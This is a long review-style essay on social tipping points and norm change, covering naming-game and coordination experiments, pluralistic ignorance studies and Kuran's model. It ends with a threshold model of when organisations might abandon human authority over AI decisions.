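The committed minority's success also depended on how many people took part in each conversation. It did best when people talked in pairs or in very large groups, and worst in groups of intermediate size. In a larger group, it is less likely that every listener already knows the new name, but when they all know it and agree on it, more people change at once. In groups of intermediate size the first effect is stronger, so the old name is more likely to survive.

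These results come from simulations, and Iacopini and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether people behave this way. They cite an analysis of changes in English and Spanish usage in which minorities as small as 0.3% seem to have prevailed. Their model shows that a very small critical mass is possible, but without a measurement of β we can't say where to expect one.

### Does it help if committed people move around?

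In the laboratory, the software paired people at random, so everyone was equally likely to meet a confederate. In everyday life, most people deal mainly with the same colleagues and neighbours. When Centola and colleagues repeated their simulations with people who each had only a few fixed contacts, chosen at random, the critical mass fell slightly but stayed above 20%.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) found that far fewer committed people were needed when they could move. The simulations placed people on grids, or in networks of mostly local links with a few long-distance ones. Ordinary people did what most of their neighbours were doing, counting both the current step and a number of remembered ones. Committed people could swap places with a neighbour. If they stayed where they were, they had to make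 up roughly 25% of the population to overturn the convention. If they moved even slightly, about a tenth of that share was enough.

A stationary committed person influences only a few neighbours, who may never see enough of the new behaviour to change. A moving one carries it into one neighbourhood after another, and the people she converts can influence their own neighbours after she leaves. A longer memory made people harder to convert, as in the laboratory model, while the size of the population made almost no difference.

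Shymanski and colleagues also found that, in many of their simulations, the minority eventually won whatever its size. The share it needed therefore depended on how long the simulation ran, and was lower after 5,000 steps than after 200. These cases have no critical mass in the strict sense, because a smaller minority only takes longer. A claim that some percentage is "enough" to overturn a convention means little without a period of time. A consultant or software supplier who works with many hospitals in turn might have the effect of a moving minority, but we can't tell from the simulations how many months or years a step would be.

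Shymanski and colleagues make clear that the model leaves out punishment, personal values and normative expectations. The laboratory experiment left them out too. The results of both therefore apply to conventions, or at most to the part of a social norm that depends on what people see others doing.

### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play a naming game in place of people. A typical group had 24 copies of the same model. In each round, two copies each chose a letter from a list, gaining 100 points each if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw a record of its last few rounds but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group. With all four models tested, groups settled on a shared letter without central direction.

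The researchers then looked at pairs of letters where a single copy with no history showed no clear preference. Groups of copies still settled on one letter more often than the other. The bias appeared once the copies had histories to respond to. In one of the models, for example, a copy whose first two rounds had both failed tended to favour the letter M. It chose M 85% of the time after one order of events, but it chose the other letter, Q, only 45% of the time after the mirror image of those events.

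This bias had a large effect on the critical mass. Ashery and colleagues started groups with everyone using one letter and added committed copies that always used the other. Overturning the letter that groups tended to favour took a larger share of committed copies than overturning the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, the share needed ranged from 2% (one copy in a group of 48) to 67%, a majority. One model's groups abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed copies.

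All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the particular percentages are weak evidence about current systems, and Ashery and colleagues don't treat the models as stand-ins for people. The study is also not fully independent of the earlier work, because Baronchelli co-wrote it, the laboratory experiment and the study of group conversations, and all three build on the naming game. However, the finding that the critical mass depends on the particular change and its direction seems likely to carry over. Even in one group with fixed habits, the minority needed to replace A with B may be much smaller than the one needed to replace B with A. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, add that a minority too small to overturn a convention directly may still succeed if the group first moves to an intermediate convention.

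## Why do some norms fail to tip when most people would gain?

In the naming experiments, researchers supplied the committed minority and told it what to say. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to volunteer, and the first people to abandon a norm usually suffer for it. A norm can therefore survive when nearly everyone who follows it would be better off without it, and even when they all know this.

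### Blue and green

Andreoni and colleagues created this situation with 1,020 students in 54 small societies, most of which had 20 members. In every period, members were paired at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm in every society. Then members began to earn more from green, one by one in random order, until all of them did. Participants knew in advance how this change would happen and how fast. When two partners chose different colours, each paid a penalty that grew with the number of members choosing the other colour. The first people to try green therefore paid the largest penalties.

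How many others must choose green before it pays to join them? Let b be what a person gains by choosing green once she prefers it, let p be the largest possible penalty, and let q be the share of others choosing green. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the share of people choosing the other colour. If she chooses green, she meets someone choosing blue with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q), so she expects to lose p(1 − q)². If she chooses blue, she expects to lose pq². The difference between the two is p(1 − 2q), so green is better when b is larger than p(1 − 2q), or

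q > 0.5 − 0.5·b/p.

The right-hand side is the tipping point. It is one half when people gain nothing from the change, and it falls as the gain grows relative to the penalty.

Some people will switch earlier because they expect their own example to make the change happen sooner. If a person expects to speed it up by γ periods, her threshold is 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p. She is willing to go first when this threshold is zero or less, so γ must be at least p/b − 1. The table shows the results of both formulas for the three tipping points that Andreoni and colleagues set.

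| b/p | Tipping point | Periods the first person must expect to save | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 43% | About 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.40 | 30% | 1.5 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.54 | 23% | About 0.9 | 5 of 6 |

When the penalty was about seven times the gain, all six societies kept choosing blue, although by the end every member would have earned more if all had chosen green. When it was two and a half times the gain or less, almost all societies switched to green. The last step of the change was quick, as in the threshold models. The third column may show why a moderate rise in the tipping point mattered so much. Based on Andreoni and colleagues' estimates of γ, more than half of people would go first when the tipping point is 30%, but only about 1% would when it is 43%, so most societies of 20 would then have nobody willing to start.

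In a fourth condition, participants chose the penalties themselves. They could have made change easy, but they set penalties that put the tipping point at 40% on average, and only one of six societies changed. Penalties rose over time. Andreoni and colleagues think people wanted to avoid the costly period in which some choose blue and others green, and they found that people who had just lost a lot to a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty for others. This condition is the closest to an ordinary social norm, because people also set the penalties for those themselves.

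The model predicted the outcome in 23 of these 24 societies. In the model, the drop from near-certain change to almost none comes at a tipping point of about 35%. None of the fixed tipping points lay between 30% and 43%, so the evidence for that exact figure comes mostly from the model.

### Why didn't faster news help?

Andreoni and colleagues then kept the tipping point at 43% and tried to change what people expected of each other.

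| What the researchers added | Societies that changed |
|---|---|
| A poll in period 14 on which colour people preferred | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about which colour most people preferred in each period, taken from other societies | 4 of 6 |
| Fewer members in each society | 3 of 6 |
| A reward for the four people who had chosen the winning colour longest | 3 of 6 |
| Instant feedback on what others were choosing | 1 of 6 |

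The poll and the public information were about people's preferences, while the instant feedback was about their behaviour. Early on, nearly everyone chooses blue regardless of what they prefer, so faster feedback mostly shows a potential instigator that she would be alone in choosing green. The norm held in five of the six societies with instant feedback, and people there tried green less often than in societies without instant feedback.

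The poll probably worked by giving participants a reason to expect others to act. They already knew that preferences were drifting towards green and roughly how fast, so they can't have learned much from it about what others wanted. But everyone saw the same result at the same moment and knew that everyone else had seen it, so each person could expect others to switch too in the next period. Someone who only knows privately that most people prefer green may still doubt that the others will move.

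Each condition had only six societies, so some of these differences may be due to chance. If the poll and the instant feedback were equally effective, a gap as large as five against one in the poll's favour would occur about 4% of the time. For public information, where the gap was four against one, the figure is about 12%.

The reward for instigators got the first people to move but often failed after that. A group of instigators formed in all six societies, but in three of them the people who were slightly less willing never followed. Instigators in general tended to be more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform. Most of them lost by moving first, and even where the norm changed, the large majority of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout.

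Publicising how many people cooperate only helps when the number is encouraging. In *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, Berger, Efferson and Vogt consider what happens when people who misjudge how many others cooperate learn the real number. Those who stayed out because they underestimated it will join, and those who joined because they overestimated it will leave. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 100 cooperate, but 20 of them do so only because they think the number is higher, and ten of the others hold back only because they think it is lower. Announcing the real number reduces the number of cooperators to 40, and the next announcement may reduce it further. Berger and colleagues cite a field study in which telling coffee drinkers how many people used reusable mugs increased mug use in a cafeteria where many already used them and reduced it in one where few did.

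### When changing sides means joining the other team

Only money and information mattered in the blue and green game, since people had no attachment to either color. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested what happens when people are attached to one of the options. Around the 2020 US presidential election, they put participants in online groups of only Republicans or only Democrats. Participants met in random pairs and earned more if they made the same choice. In some groups the two options were labeled @ and #. In the others they were labeled with partisan images, which didn't affect earnings. Among the groups with images, every Republican group settled on a triumphant Trump and every Democratic group on a triumphant Biden, faster than the groups with neutral labels settled on a symbol.

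Once a group had a norm, the researchers changed the payoffs of some randomly chosen members so that they earned more from the other option, whatever their partners did. The remaining members still only needed to match their partners. If the whole group had switched, nobody would have lost money and some would have gained.

Ehret and colleagues measured how far the change spread beyond the people they had paid to make it. They call this the spillover and express it as a share of the largest spread possible. If an intervention targets 40% of a group, for example, a spillover of zero means 40% end up choosing the new option, and 100% means everyone does. With neutral labels, the average spillover was 69%, which in this example would bring the total to about 81%. With partisan images, the average was slightly below zero, but the difference from zero was not statistically significant.

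The groups with partisan images stayed divided until the end. Some of the members with new payoffs switched, others refused, and most of the remaining members kept to the old norm, so people repeatedly failed to match and lost money. A failed attempt to tip a norm can therefore leave people worse off than either the old norm or the new one would. The groups probably split because their members differed in how much money it took to make them choose the other side's picture. Political disagreement can't explain the split, because everyone in a group supported the same party.

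Female genital cutting, the removal or injury of parts of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons, was customary in the Meru district of Kenya when a council of local men banned it in 1956. Many people regarded the council as a tool of the colonial power. Over the next three years thousands defied the ban, and some girls cut each other with razor blades. *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, 2020) describes this defiance as partly an assertion of cultural identity. In the paper's models, people sometimes copy their own group and sometimes do the opposite of another group. As the second tendency grows, a change that would otherwise spread to everyone often stops at the boundary between the groups, and one group keeps the old practice to be different from the other.

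If doctors or judges saw having the final say over AI systems as part of their professional identity, some might keep it even after it stopped benefiting them, and the profession might split instead of tipping. However, partisan images in the weeks around an election are an extreme case, and most professions have no rival group to define themselves against.

### Whom should an intervention try to persuade?

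Efferson, Vogt and Fehr argue that starting with the people readiest to change is probably the worst choice for anyone who hopes the change will spread by itself. Programmes against genital cutting have often started this way, working with families and communities who already favoured giving it up.

In the drift example, thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 40% and a standard deviation of 15 points. If an intervention makes some people give up the old behaviour unconditionally, how many it must convert before everyone else follows depends on which people it converts.

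| People converted | Share needed before everyone follows |
|---|---|
| Those with the lowest thresholds | 34% |
| A random sample | 12% |
| Those with the highest thresholds | 11% |

If the intervention converts the 20% who are most ready to switch, nobody follows, because the next person will switch only once about 27% have. Converting 20% at random leaves most of the ready people still able to follow, and the rest switch after them. People with low thresholds pass a change on by being the first to follow, so an intervention that targets them leaves fewer early followers. The rewards for instigators in the blue and green game may have had the same weakness, since they moved the keenest people and did nothing for the next keenest.

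Targeting the most resistant people comes out best in the table only because the example assumes they all give in. A field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities found that the people most in favour of cutting were the least likely to respond. If only half of the resistant people gave in, the intervention in the example would have to reach about 22% of the group.

People also tend to associate with others who think as they do. In the simulations of Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, this generally made targeting either extreme less effective, because the converts were concentrated in a few circles. A random sample puts some converts in every circle, and choosing one doesn't require measuring thresholds. Random targeting was the most reliable choice overall, though not always the best.

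The distribution of thresholds before the intervention mattered more than any of these choices. Change spread widely when most people had low thresholds, whomever the intervention targeted, but hardly spread when most had high ones. Berger and colleagues illustrate how much the distribution can vary with three examples, whose tipping points are 10%, 50% and 90%. They expect thresholds to be higher when the new behaviour demands more of the individual, such as taking an eight-hour train journey instead of a two-hour flight.

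### The dispute over genital cutting

For years, development agencies treated genital cutting as a standard example of a norm that could tip. On this view, families cut their daughters so that they can marry, and a marriage requires both families to have the same practice. Suppose a family values a marriage at 10 and the harm from cutting at 2. If a share x of families cut, then cutting is worth 10x − 2 and not cutting is worth 10(1 − x). The two are equal when x is 60%, so everyone ends up cutting if the share starts above that and stops if it starts below. A programme therefore only has to persuade slightly more than 40% of families to stop together, which is why many programmes have held public declarations.

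If this account is right, almost every community should have a cutting rate near zero or near 100%. In *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015) checked this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Rather than rely on parents' reports, they used the local custom of putting henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, which leaves traces on the toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the feet of girls entering primary school, and doctors asked the girls whether and when they had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

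One community had a cutting rate of 100%. The others were spread between the extremes, and when Efferson and colleagues ranked them, there was no gap between communities that cut and communities that didn't. Families who cut often lived next door to families who didn't. A test of unconscious attitudes with 2,260 adults also showed no split. The scores formed one cluster, when two camps with opposite norms should have produced two.

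The study's finding is narrower than its title suggests. Every community had some families who said they would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, and Efferson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown coordination to be irrelevant. They also didn't test any programmes. The study doesn't rule out that cutting is a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because families may fear disapproval for reasons unrelated to finding a husband. *The role of older women in contesting norms associated with female genital mutilation/cutting in Senegambia* lists ethnic identity, religion, honour and rites of passage among the concerns that may sustain the practice.

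In the most direct reply, *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting*, Wander and Shell-Duncan (2020) surveyed 1,220 mothers in Senegal and The Gambia and found that cutting rates clustered at high and low levels, as the coordination account predicts. They also point out that a middling rate can hide two norms, because ethnic groups with different traditions may share a village but mix mainly with their own members, so that one group cuts and the other doesn't. This is a good objection to judging by a village's cutting rate alone, but it doesn't explain the results from Gezira very well. Two norms side by side should have produced two clusters of attitudes there, however people arranged their marriages.

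The account may fit some places and not others. Novak (2017), in *Persistent norms and tipping points*, used data on 7,500 women in Burkina Faso to argue that households have different thresholds, so a community can settle at an intermediate rate even though every household pays attention to the others.

The newest test is *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* (Myers, Gurmu and colleagues, 2025). Among 5,163 adults in a rural district, only 6.3% said they wanted cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law, and about 90% thought their neighbours would disapprove of a family that arranged it. Myers and colleagues conclude that neither coordination nor expectations about others sustain the practice there, although respondents were more likely to support it if the people they chatted with, respected or borrowed money from also did.

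This is weaker evidence against the coordination account than it first appears. Cutting is illegal in Ethiopia, so some people may have hidden their support, and a 2016 survey of the same population using indirect questions put support at 22%. In interviews there in 2010, 90% of married women said they had been cut. Support may have fallen slowly or collapsed within a few years, and a survey taken after most of it had gone can't show what people expected of each other when nearly every family took part.

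## How can a norm outlive the belief in it, and why does it then collapse?

In the Ethiopian district, most people rejected genital cutting and believed their neighbours rejected it too. But people can misjudge what others think. In research published in 1931, the psychologist Daniel Katz asked American students about admitting members of racial minorities to their fraternities. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection, but they consistently voted to keep minorities out. According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), most members favoured admission but believed they were outnumbered.

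Bicchieri's conditional followers act on what they believe about others, so they can keep following a norm after most of them have stopped believing in it.

### Hiding a view and misjudging a group

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. Preference falsification occurs when people publicly state preferences they do not hold because they perceive social pressure to do so. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

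Suppose a company's employees agree over lunch that their manager's plan is hopeless, then praise it at the afternoon meeting. They are falsifying their preferences, but they all know what the others think. People can also misjudge each other's views without anyone lying. A 1972 study at Vassar College found that students overestimated how liberal their peers were, apparently because the most liberal students and staff were also the most outspoken. Prison guards and prisoners have made similar mistakes about their own side, partly because those with the most hardline views tended to appoint themselves spokesmen.

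Preference falsification can cause pluralistic ignorance because listeners can't easily tell a sincere statement from an insincere one. The resulting mistaken belief about the group then gives more people a reason to pretend. Imagine an office of 100 people in which 70 privately dislike a rule, but 60 of those 70 pretend to support it. A newcomer sees 90 supporters and 10 opponents. If she dislikes the rule, she will probably conclude that she is unusual and pretend to support it too, so the next newcomer will see 91 supporters.

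A more suspicious newcomer, knowing that she herself is pretending, might guess that others are too. Pluralistic ignorance lasts because people often fail to make that inference. When a lecturer asks if there are any questions, confused students stay silent for fear of looking stupid, but each assumes the others are silent because they understand.

The sociologist Robert Merton associated pluralistic ignorance with groups whose members can hardly observe one another. The students can all see each other, but what they see is misleading. The human-authority norm is closer to Merton's case, since doctors rarely see whether colleagues elsewhere overrule an AI system. Whether people hide their real attitudes to AI decisions is a separate question.

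### Drinking at Princeton

The best-known study of pluralistic ignorance is *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), by the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller. They asked 132 Princeton undergraduates to rate, from 1 to 11, how comfortable they and the average student felt with students' drinking habits. The students' own ratings averaged about 5.3, but they put the average student at about 7. Men were more comfortable than women (about 6.0 against 4.7), but both overestimated the average. If the sample was typical and the answers were honest, students in general overestimated how comfortable their peers were with drinking on campus.

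*Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes an earlier survey with a similar result. Almost two thirds of students agreed that getting drunk occasionally was fine if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities, and fewer than 20% chose either of two more permissive statements. But over 60% thought one of those two statements described the general attitude on campus.

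Prentice and Miller also found that male students' own attitudes moved over time towards the position they wrongly attributed to the average student. A norm that has lost most of its private support may therefore regain some, because people adjust their views to match what they wrongly think most others believe.

Schroeder and Prentice tested what happens when students learn that they misjudge each other's comfort with drinking. Soon after arriving at Princeton, 452 first-year students took part in one of two kinds of discussion. Some groups talked about the evidence for this misperception, and the others talked about making responsible personal decisions. Four to six months later, students who had discussed the misperception reported drinking significantly less than the others.

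The discussion seems to have worked by weakening the norm, rather than by lowering how much drinking students thought their peers approved of. Students apparently felt less pressure once they doubted that everyone else was comfortable with drinking, even without settling on a new standard. This suggests that a norm can lose some of its force before people agree on what should replace it. However, only some of the students completed the follow-up, and the drinking data were self-reported.

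Much of this research has the same problem of relying on self-reports. In one survey discussed on The Society Pages, a sociology website, 21% of students reported drinking on 10 to 29 occasions in the previous month, while students believed that more than half did. According to the site, students may have understated their own drinking, in which case their beliefs about others were more accurate than they looked. Similarly, some of Prentice and Miller's students may have claimed to be less comfortable with drinking than they were.

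### What Saudi men believed about other men

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied a norm with much larger economic consequences and checked more carefully whether people answered honestly. In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. In October 2017, the researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew about half of the others in the room.

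The men answered anonymously on their phones. When asked whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, 87% said yes. They then guessed how many of the others in their session had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

People also tend to overestimate how similar others are to them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Here, men who supported women working guessed that about 19 of the 29 others also supported it, which was still too low, while men who opposed it guessed that about 13 did.

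The researchers showed a random half of the men how the men in their session had actually answered. Each man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men to ask what had happened since.

| Outcome | Men not told | Men told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
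| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had been interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support | 44% | 57% |

The increases in applications and interviews were statistically significant, but the increase in employment was not. Among men who had underestimated the others, the information raised sign-ups from 21% to 34%, while it had no clear effect on the rest. We would expect this pattern if mistaken beliefs had been holding people back, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

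In another experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work as interviewers, either by phone from home or face to face in shopping malls for 20% more pay. When the company told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home, the share choosing the malls rose from 18% to about 33%. The share who turned up to do that job rose from 15% to about 26%.

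These are substantial effects for a single piece of information, but the norm did not tip. About two thirds of the informed men still took the gift card, and months later they still thought only 57% of their neighbours supported women working. Each man had seen the result on his own phone and, unlike the players who saw the poll in the blue and green game, had no particular reason to think everyone else had seen it too.

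A likely reason for the misperception is that people rarely talked about the subject. In a later survey of 703 Saudi men, 59% said their male friends and relatives rarely or very rarely discussed whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Men in the circles that discussed it least underestimated support by an average of 40 percentage points, compared with four points in circles that discussed it very often. But Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the causation could run the other way, because men who think others are conservative may avoid the subject.

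### How much of the gap comes from the question?

If the men had just said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, the 87% would be too high and their guesses about each other might have been right. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in their national survey of about 1,500 men. One group read three statements about the labour market, and another read the same three plus the statement about women working. Each man said only how many statements he agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. From the difference between the two groups' averages, they estimated that 80% supported women working, close to the 82% who said so when asked directly. This makes it unlikely that many men were lying about their own views.

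The earlier study doesn't show what the men meant by agreeing. In *A Family of Norms*, Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023) asked 477 students at a university in Riyadh about several related statements. As in the earlier study, the students underestimated support for the general statement that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But only 14% of male students and 23% of female students disagreed with the statement that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job, and students who misjudged their peers on this question mostly thought them less conservative than they were.

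Alkhuzam and colleagues then told half of the students how many supported women working. This had no clear effect on whether students expected to work themselves. It also lowered male students' estimates of how many of their male peers rejected the idea that young children suffer when their mothers work (about 20%, compared with 30% among those who weren't told). Perhaps people who learn they were wrong about one belief rely more on another that supports the same conclusion.

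The two studies don't contradict each other, because the students, most of them unmarried, were predicting their own careers, while the men in the hotel were making a choice about their wives. But a man can sincerely think that women should be allowed to work and also sincerely prefer that his own wife stay at home with their children. Researchers who ask only the general question may conclude that a norm has lost its private support when people still believe in much of what sustains it.

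Neither study shows how a whole country's norm changes. The share of Saudi women in the labour force rose from 17.4% in 2017 to 23.2% in 2019, but the government introduced major reforms over the same period, so we can't say how much of the increase came from men learning what other men thought.

### Kuran's model

Timur Kuran, the economist mentioned earlier in connection with threshold models, tried to explain how hidden opposition can come into the open all at once. He developed the model in articles in 1989 and 1991 and in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In it, a person deciding what to say in public weighs

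- what she privately wants, and whether speaking up would help to bring it about
- how other people will reward or punish her for what she says
- how much she values speaking truthfully.

In a large society, one person's voice hardly affects the outcome, so in deciding whether to say what she thinks, she mostly weighs social pressure against the discomfort of pretending. Her private preference still matters, because the more she dislikes the government, the more uncomfortable it is to praise it.

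We can turn this into a threshold with a simple version of the model. Let e be the discomfort a person feels when she publicly supports a government she opposes. Let c be the penalty for opposing it alone, and suppose the penalty shrinks in proportion to the share S of people who are already in open opposition, so that she faces c(1 − S). She speaks out when e is at least c(1 − S), or

S ≥ 1 − e/c.

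If her discomfort is 2 and the penalty for opposing alone is 10, she waits until 80% of people have joined the opposition. If the penalty falls to 4, she needs only 50%, and if it falls to 2, she will speak out alone. Her threshold also falls if she comes to dislike the government more, but it can fall without any change in her opinion.

Kuran's example is a society of ten people who use the same rule as Granovetter's rioters to decide whether to oppose the government. The first two rows of the table show this example, the next two show his variation on it, and the last row shows a further variation.

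| Thresholds of the ten people (%) | People in open opposition |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
| 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |
| 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 100 | 10% |

At first, only the person with a threshold of 0 opposes the government. Then the second person has an unpleasant experience at a government office, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. She joins the opposition, which spreads from person to person until it reaches 90%. In the variation, the third person has a threshold of 30 instead of 20, so when the second person has the same experience and joins, nobody follows her.

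In the last row, people are on average much more willing to oppose the government than in the second row. Eight of them would join the opposition if they saw just two opponents, but there is only one, so none of them joins. Widespread discontent is therefore not enough to bring a government down.

In the first, third and fifth societies, one person in ten openly opposes the government, so each looks the same to an observer. Yet the same event could start a revolution in one and barely affect another. Kuran thinks this is why such collapses surprise everyone, including the people who bring them about. People hide their views from each other as well as from the government, and nobody can know other people's thresholds.

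In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) instructed AI agents to privately oppose a policy. The agents still went along with it in public 64% to 94% of the time, depending on the language model. A lone dissenter set off a cascade in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in at most 26% with each of the other seven models. We can't infer much about human norms from these results, because YS assigned the agents' private beliefs and counted neutral statements as conforming.

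### Eastern Europe in 1989

Kuran's main case is the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe. He borrows an example from the Czech playwright Václav Havel, who described a greengrocer displaying the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. The greengrocer doesn't care about the slogan and only wants to avoid trouble. But anyone walking past sees one more shop that seems to support the government, and has one more reason to display the slogan too.

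In the model's terms, two things changed in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, made it increasingly clear that Soviet troops wouldn't rescue the governments of Eastern Europe, which reduced the expected penalty for opposing them. Unpunished protests also made the opposition more visible. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, in East Germany, and the security forces didn't shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Success in one country encouraged people in the next, who had seen a government much like their own give way.

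Kuran cites a poll from a few months after the Wall opened, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and only 5% said they had expected it a year earlier. The real share who expected it was probably no higher, since people usually have some reason to claim they saw a great event coming.

But surprise doesn't show that Kuran's explanation is right. Many East Europeans may have known that their neighbours disliked the government. Soviet troops had crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and ended a period of reform in Czechoslovakia in 1968, so fear of another invasion could have kept people quiet even if they judged public opinion correctly. On that account, people were falsifying their preferences without much pluralistic ignorance, and the change in Soviet policy was the main cause of the collapse. The model can accommodate this, since a lower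 penalty lowers everyone's threshold. But the same events fit both a society where people misjudged each other's views and one where they were simply afraid.

It is also hard to find out after a revolution what people privately thought before it. Once a government has fallen, its former supporters have good reason to say they always opposed it. Kuran recognises this and uses it to help explain why revolutions look inevitable in hindsight. But it also weakens the evidence for his account, because reports of long-hidden opposition may be preference falsification too, now in favour of the winning side. One eyewitness in the crowds in Warsaw, Budapest, Berlin and Prague later wrote in The New York Review of Books that historians had learned a good deal about the high politics of 1989 but little new about the causes of the mass protests.

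If we infer people's thresholds from what happened, the model can explain any outcome. We would conclude that the thresholds were close together if the norm collapsed, and that there was a gap between them if it survived. The model convincingly explains how a sudden collapse is possible, but to test it on a particular norm we would need to measure private views beforehand, as the Saudi study did.

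### When one event makes a hidden view acceptable

In Kuran's example, opposition spreads from one person to the next. A single public event can also change many people's beliefs about each other at once. Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin studied such a case in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, they recruited people online in states where Donald Trump was almost certain to win. They offered each participant a small bonus for authorising a donation to an anti-immigrant organisation. Some participants believed their decision would stay private, while others believed someone from the research team might contact them about it.

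A little over half agreed to the donation in private, but only about a third did so when they thought someone might find out. This difference largely disappeared among people whom the researchers had first told that Trump was certain to win their state. After he won the election, it also disappeared among people who had not been told this. The change came mainly from people whose decisions might become known. They seem to have become less worried about what others would think of them, rather than more hostile to immigrants.

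They had some reason to worry less about disapproval. In a second experiment, people punished someone less for publicly expressing a xenophobic view in a place where that view was more popular. A public event can therefore weaken a norm by making people both less afraid of disapproval and less disapproving of others.

The norm in this case discouraged people from expressing hostility to immigrants, and many people sincerely supported it. A public event can weaken even a norm like this if people who already disagreed with it conclude that fewer others would object than they had thought. They may be wrong about that, and an event that corrects one mistaken belief about what others think may leave people with another. Many people voted for Trump for reasons unrelated to immigration, so his victory was an unreliable guide to how many Americans approved of xenophobic views.

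## Is human authority over AI a convention or a costly restraint?

The photograph's name was a convention, whereas the norm against open hostility to immigrants is a restraint norm, because it requires some people to hold back things they would like to say. The norm of human authority over AI could be either, and organisations in different fields may keep it for different reasons.

If human authority over AI is a convention, a hospital keeps its doctors in charge because its insurer, its partner hospitals, the courts and its patients expect it to. It would gain little by being the only hospital to give an AI system the final say, but it would follow if other hospitals did. If human authority is a restraint, the hospital would gain by giving an AI system the final say today, even if no other hospital did. It holds back only because others would punish it or because its doctors believe it would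 be wrong.

The effects of a flip also depend on which reading is correct. Organisations that abandon a convention together may end up as well off as before, but if they abandon a restraint, they may all lose, as in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, insurers might all save money by letting AI systems refuse claims, and then find that customers no longer trust any of them.

### One formula for both readings

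Suppose a field contains many similar organisations, and a share x of them has delegated. An organisation that hasn't done so yet has three things to weigh:

- its private gain g from delegating, such as lower costs or faster decisions, minus anything it thinks it would lose
- pressure from those that have delegated, which is kx, so it reaches k when everyone else has
- sanctions from those that haven't delegated, which are s(1 − x), so they shrink as more organisations delegate.

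Delegation is then better than sign-off by a human who can still refuse if

g + kx − s(1 − x)

is above zero. This happens when x is larger than (s − g)/(s + k), which is the tipping point. If k equals s, the tipping point becomes 0.5 − 0.5g/s, the threshold that Andreoni and colleagues tested in the blue and green game.

The table shows the tipping point when s is 5. The numbers are illustrative and aren't estimates for any real profession.

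| Private gain (g) | No pressure from others (k = 0) | Some pressure (k = 3) | Pressure as strong as the sanction (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Never tips | 75% | 60% |
| 0 | 100% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 37.5% | 30% |
| 4 | 20% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a pure convention, g is zero and only the other two terms matter. A pure restraint norm has a positive g and no pressure from others, as in the lower rows of the k = 0 column. Most real cases are probably a mixture of the two.

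Better AI raises g, which shrinks the minority needed to overturn the norm. When k is 3, raising g from 2 to 4 lowers the tipping point from 37.5% to 12.5%. In a field of 80 hospitals, the number that would have to delegate regardless of what the others do falls from just over 30 to just over 10. Once g reaches 5, a hospital loses nothing by delegating first, and the norm fails even if no minority is committed to delegating.

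Some people prefer human decisions even when an AI system is cheaper, and for them g may be negative. If g is −1, three quarters of the field would have to delegate before the rest followed. If g is below −k, delegating leaves them worse off even when everyone else has done it.

Real organisations differ in how much they would gain, so the norm could fail well before the average gain equals the sanction. Suppose s is 5, k is 3, and gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2. An organisation that gains g then has a threshold of (5 − g)/8, and the thresholds have the same spread as in the drift example. The norm collapses when the average gain reaches about 2.7, just over half the sanction, because the organisations that gain most abandon it first and put pressure on the rest.

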